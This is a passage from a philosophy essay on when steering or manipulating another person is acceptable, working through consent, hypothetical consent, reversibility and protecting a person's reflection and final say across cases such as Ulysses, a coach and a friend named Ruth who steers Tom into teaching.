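Buss therefore gives Tom good reason not to object to manipulation as such. But she doesn't show that autonomy is irrelevant, because a person can want both to run her own life and to have romance in it. According to Piper (2015), in *Autonomy and the Demands of Love*, David Velleman thinks that what it makes sense to care about, out of love for someone, is that nothing impedes her autonomy. A lover who cared about that could still flirt, but he couldn't treat Cordelia as Johannes did.

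### When she said yes, or would have

Prior consent explains why the coach may shout. But some consent deserves suspicion. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to suit their limited options. A woman whose family taught her that wives obey may sincerely agree to let her husband run her life. People can also accept steering they never agreed to. In an example from Martin and Strudler, a soldier coming home from Iraq wants to surprise her husband, so a friend gets him to the airport by pretending to need his help. The friend couldn't have asked for his consent without spoiling the surprise.

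Perhaps it is enough that the husband would have agreed. Enoch considers two reasons to doubt that such hypothetical consent can ever matter. One is that it is no consent at all, just as water that might have been there doesn't quench anyone's thirst. The other is that it seems to add nothing to the person's reasons for consenting. If an unconscious patient would have agreed to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems reason enough to give it to her.

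Enoch answers the second doubt with a comparison from science. A substance's solubility in water can explain what happens in a cell, even though physics explains why it is soluble, because other soluble substances with different structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of love of life, fear of death or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. The doctors don't need to know which, because the fact that she would have agreed permits them to treat her.

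Enoch answers the first doubt by saying that it depends on why we wanted consent. Suppose two more unconscious patients need transfusions. One would refuse because he is terrified of needles, and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the man but have at least some reason not to treat the woman. Her faith is central to who she is, whereas he may see his fear as something to overcome. So knowing what people would agree to, in conditions that bring out their deep commitments, can help us avoid alienating them from their own lives.

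What a person would have wanted can't replace their final say. When Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter keeps it from him for the sake of his health, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently in other circumstances. This is even clearer with sex, where no claim about what someone would have wanted can override their refusal.

Enoch also mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Tom may be like this colleague. If Ruth had said, "I think you should teach, so come and meet some teachers," he would probably have gone. He resents that she didn't ask, and she can't answer this by proving that he would have said yes.

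### Open, reversible and indifferent

If Ruth had been open about her plan, Tom could have allowed for the influence of the cheerful company and gone to see some lawyers as well. But openness isn't enough to make steering acceptable, since Irving hides nothing when he warns Tonya that he will sulk unless she does what he wants.

Reversibility explains only part of which steering people accept. It helps to explain why they tolerate a pension default that they can change with a form, but would be furious if their employer locked up their savings for forty years. Tom, though, could have left teaching on any day of those ten years, and he still minds. A steerer who changes what people want doesn't need to stop them from going back, because they won't want to. People are also grateful for some steering that nobody can reverse, such as when parents push their daughter to learn to read.

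Some people propose that a person who influences someone else shouldn't care what the other person ends up thinking or doing. A counsellor who explains a genetic test to a couple, with no view about whether they should have children, meets this standard. But she isn't steering them, because steering means aiming at a result. Indifference is therefore a way to avoid steering people, and we can't use it to decide which steering is acceptable.

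Indifference also rules out good teaching, since good teachers care what their pupils come to believe. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes rejects indifference for the brain-like AI he works on, because he doesn't think such an AI could explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understood it. He would prefer it to behave like a "disagreeable nerd", spotting where people are confused and looking for a clearer explanation. A biology teacher can want her pupils to believe in evolution, as long as her lessons leave them able to find out if she is wrong.

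This is harder to apply when she teaches values, since no experiment can show her pupils whether they ought to eat meat. She can still present the best case against her own view and accept that some pupils may be convinced by it. Byrnes also considers the idea that influence is good counsel if it moves a person towards what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. But Ruth could say that she did this for Tom, and even if she were right, he would not have done the reflecting himself.

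### Writing the preference down

None of these conditions is enough on its own, so it may help to spell out the preference and what it implies. A person might wish never to be steered, never to be steered without her consent, or never to have her reflection or final say bypassed.

| Case | Never be steered | Never without consent | Never bypass reflection or final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew keeps Ulysses tied up | Rules it out | Allows it | Rules it out |
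| A coach shouts a runner through another lap | Rules it out | Allows it | Allows it |
| A friend recommends a novel unasked | Rules it out | Rules it out | Allows it |
| Parents teach a child to share | Rules it out | Rules it out | Mostly allows it |
| A friend lies to get the soldier's husband to the airport | Rules it out | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Ruth gets the law firms to reject Tom | Rules it out | Rules it out | Rules it out |
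| Ruth arranges the first dinners | Rules it out | Rules it out | Unclear |
| Ruth arranges the dinners that cure his resentment | Rules it out | Rules it out | Unclear |

Hardly anyone could endorse a wish never to be steered after looking at the first column. Requiring consent would allow the steering of Ulysses and the runner, but it would forbid people to recommend novels. Protecting reflection and the final say gives better answers about novels and children, but it would require the crew to untie Ulysses. It also gives no clear answer about either round of dinners, because Tom could still think for himself at all of them, and his complaint is that Ruth chose what he had to think about.

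We can repair this by forbidding people to rig reflection, or fix its conclusion in advance, and by allowing exceptions for prior agreement:

> Nobody may rig my reflection or take away my final say over what is mine to decide, unless I agreed to it beforehand and nobody rigged that agreement.

This rule lets the crew keep Ulysses at the mast. It also counts against the dinners that cured Tom's resentment, since Ruth would have arranged the same company whether or not he had good reason to resent her. At the first dinners, it was acceptable for Ruth to invite Tom to meet teachers, but she was wrong to keep the lawyers away, because he would then probably have chosen teaching even if law had suited him better. The lie about the airport still breaks the rule, though only for an hour or so and about something trivial. It seems more natural to say that the husband won't care than to complicate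 the rule to fit his case.

The phrase "what is mine to decide" can be interpreted in many ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. Greenspan also doubts that autonomy is as central to close personal relationships as it is elsewhere, though she thinks it still limits what people may do in them. Two friends might agree that either may trick the other into taking a holiday, while another pair might find this outrageous. Someone who hates being nudged, even towards healthier food, will want a stricter wording, and these cases don't show that she is wrong to want it.

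### Against health, safety and other people

We wrote this rule to fit the cases in the table, so it proves little that it fits them. Suppose a man with early dementia insists on driving, and his wife falsely tells him that the car is at the garage for repairs. She bypasses his judgement and takes the decision away from him, but driving endangers other people, so it was never entirely his to decide. Most people would forgive her at once, though they might also think it a pity that she had to lie.

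The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which an objection to manipulation can give way. Something more important may outweigh it, or it may not apply at all, as when a poker player bluffs. If it is only outweighed, the person steering still has reason to prefer an honest method. The poker player has no such reason, but the wife does, so she should first ask their doctor to talk to her husband, and lie only if that fails. In the encyclopedia's own example, an interrogator named Irving manipulates Tonya, a terrorist, into saying where she has hidden a bomb. Philosophers can disagree about whether he has any moral reason to prefer an honest method, but almost nobody thinks he should let the bomb go off.

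A person can also steer others too little. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme, and at the other she puts people who don't offer useful advice or who let a drunk guest drive home. A friend who never interfered with anything Tom did, out of respect for him, would be a poor friend.

The right choice is less clear when only the person herself is in danger. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. His manipulation supports a decision she made herself, and it seems right on balance. An honest way to help her would still have been better, and unlike Ulysses, she hadn't asked to be held to her decision.

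Enoch thinks that overriding a conscious patient's refusal is less serious when the refusal comes from a fear of needles than when it comes from religious faith, though he isn't sure that either is permissible. Ordinary people may care more than this suggests about the patient having the final say. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* reports studies in which people counted a person's consent as valid if she was capable of making autonomous decisions, even when the decision itself was neither rational nor authentic. If they think of refusals the same way, they would give the frightened patient's refusal as much weight as the believer's. But the studies concerned consent, and people may be less strict about honoring a refusal that will kill the patient.

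A reflective person could therefore easily set the preference aside when other people are in danger, and sometimes when her own life is in danger and there is no time to talk. She would have much less reason to do so for a better job or a happier decade. Ruth's aim of sparing Tom an unhappy career was serious, but she had a whole year when she could have told him what she thought.

### Giving it up for good

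Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end that freedom. The argument is weaker than it sounds, since people also give up some future freedom when they have children or take out a thirty-year mortgage, though a mortgage leaves them free to decide how they feel about it.

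Tom could sensibly let Ruth choose his pension and his holidays until he tells her to stop. If he also lets her shape his opinions, his right to stop her gives him little protection, because she could make sure he never wants to use it. He could protect himself by spending a month every year away from her, with people she didn't choose, and then deciding, away from her influence, whether to continue.

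Suppose that at thirty Tom refuses even this safeguard and signs a paper telling Ruth to ignore any later change of mind. At fifty, he changes his mind. If Ruth holds him to the paper, she has to claim that the younger Tom knew better, although he had never lived under the arrangement and the older Tom has done so for twenty years. The crew had a far better reason to ignore Ulysses, because they knew the song was making him beg and would soon be over. A reflective person can ask her friends to hold her to a decision while she is drunk or has an illness whose effects she already knows, but she has little reason to ask them to do so after she has thought again with a clear head.
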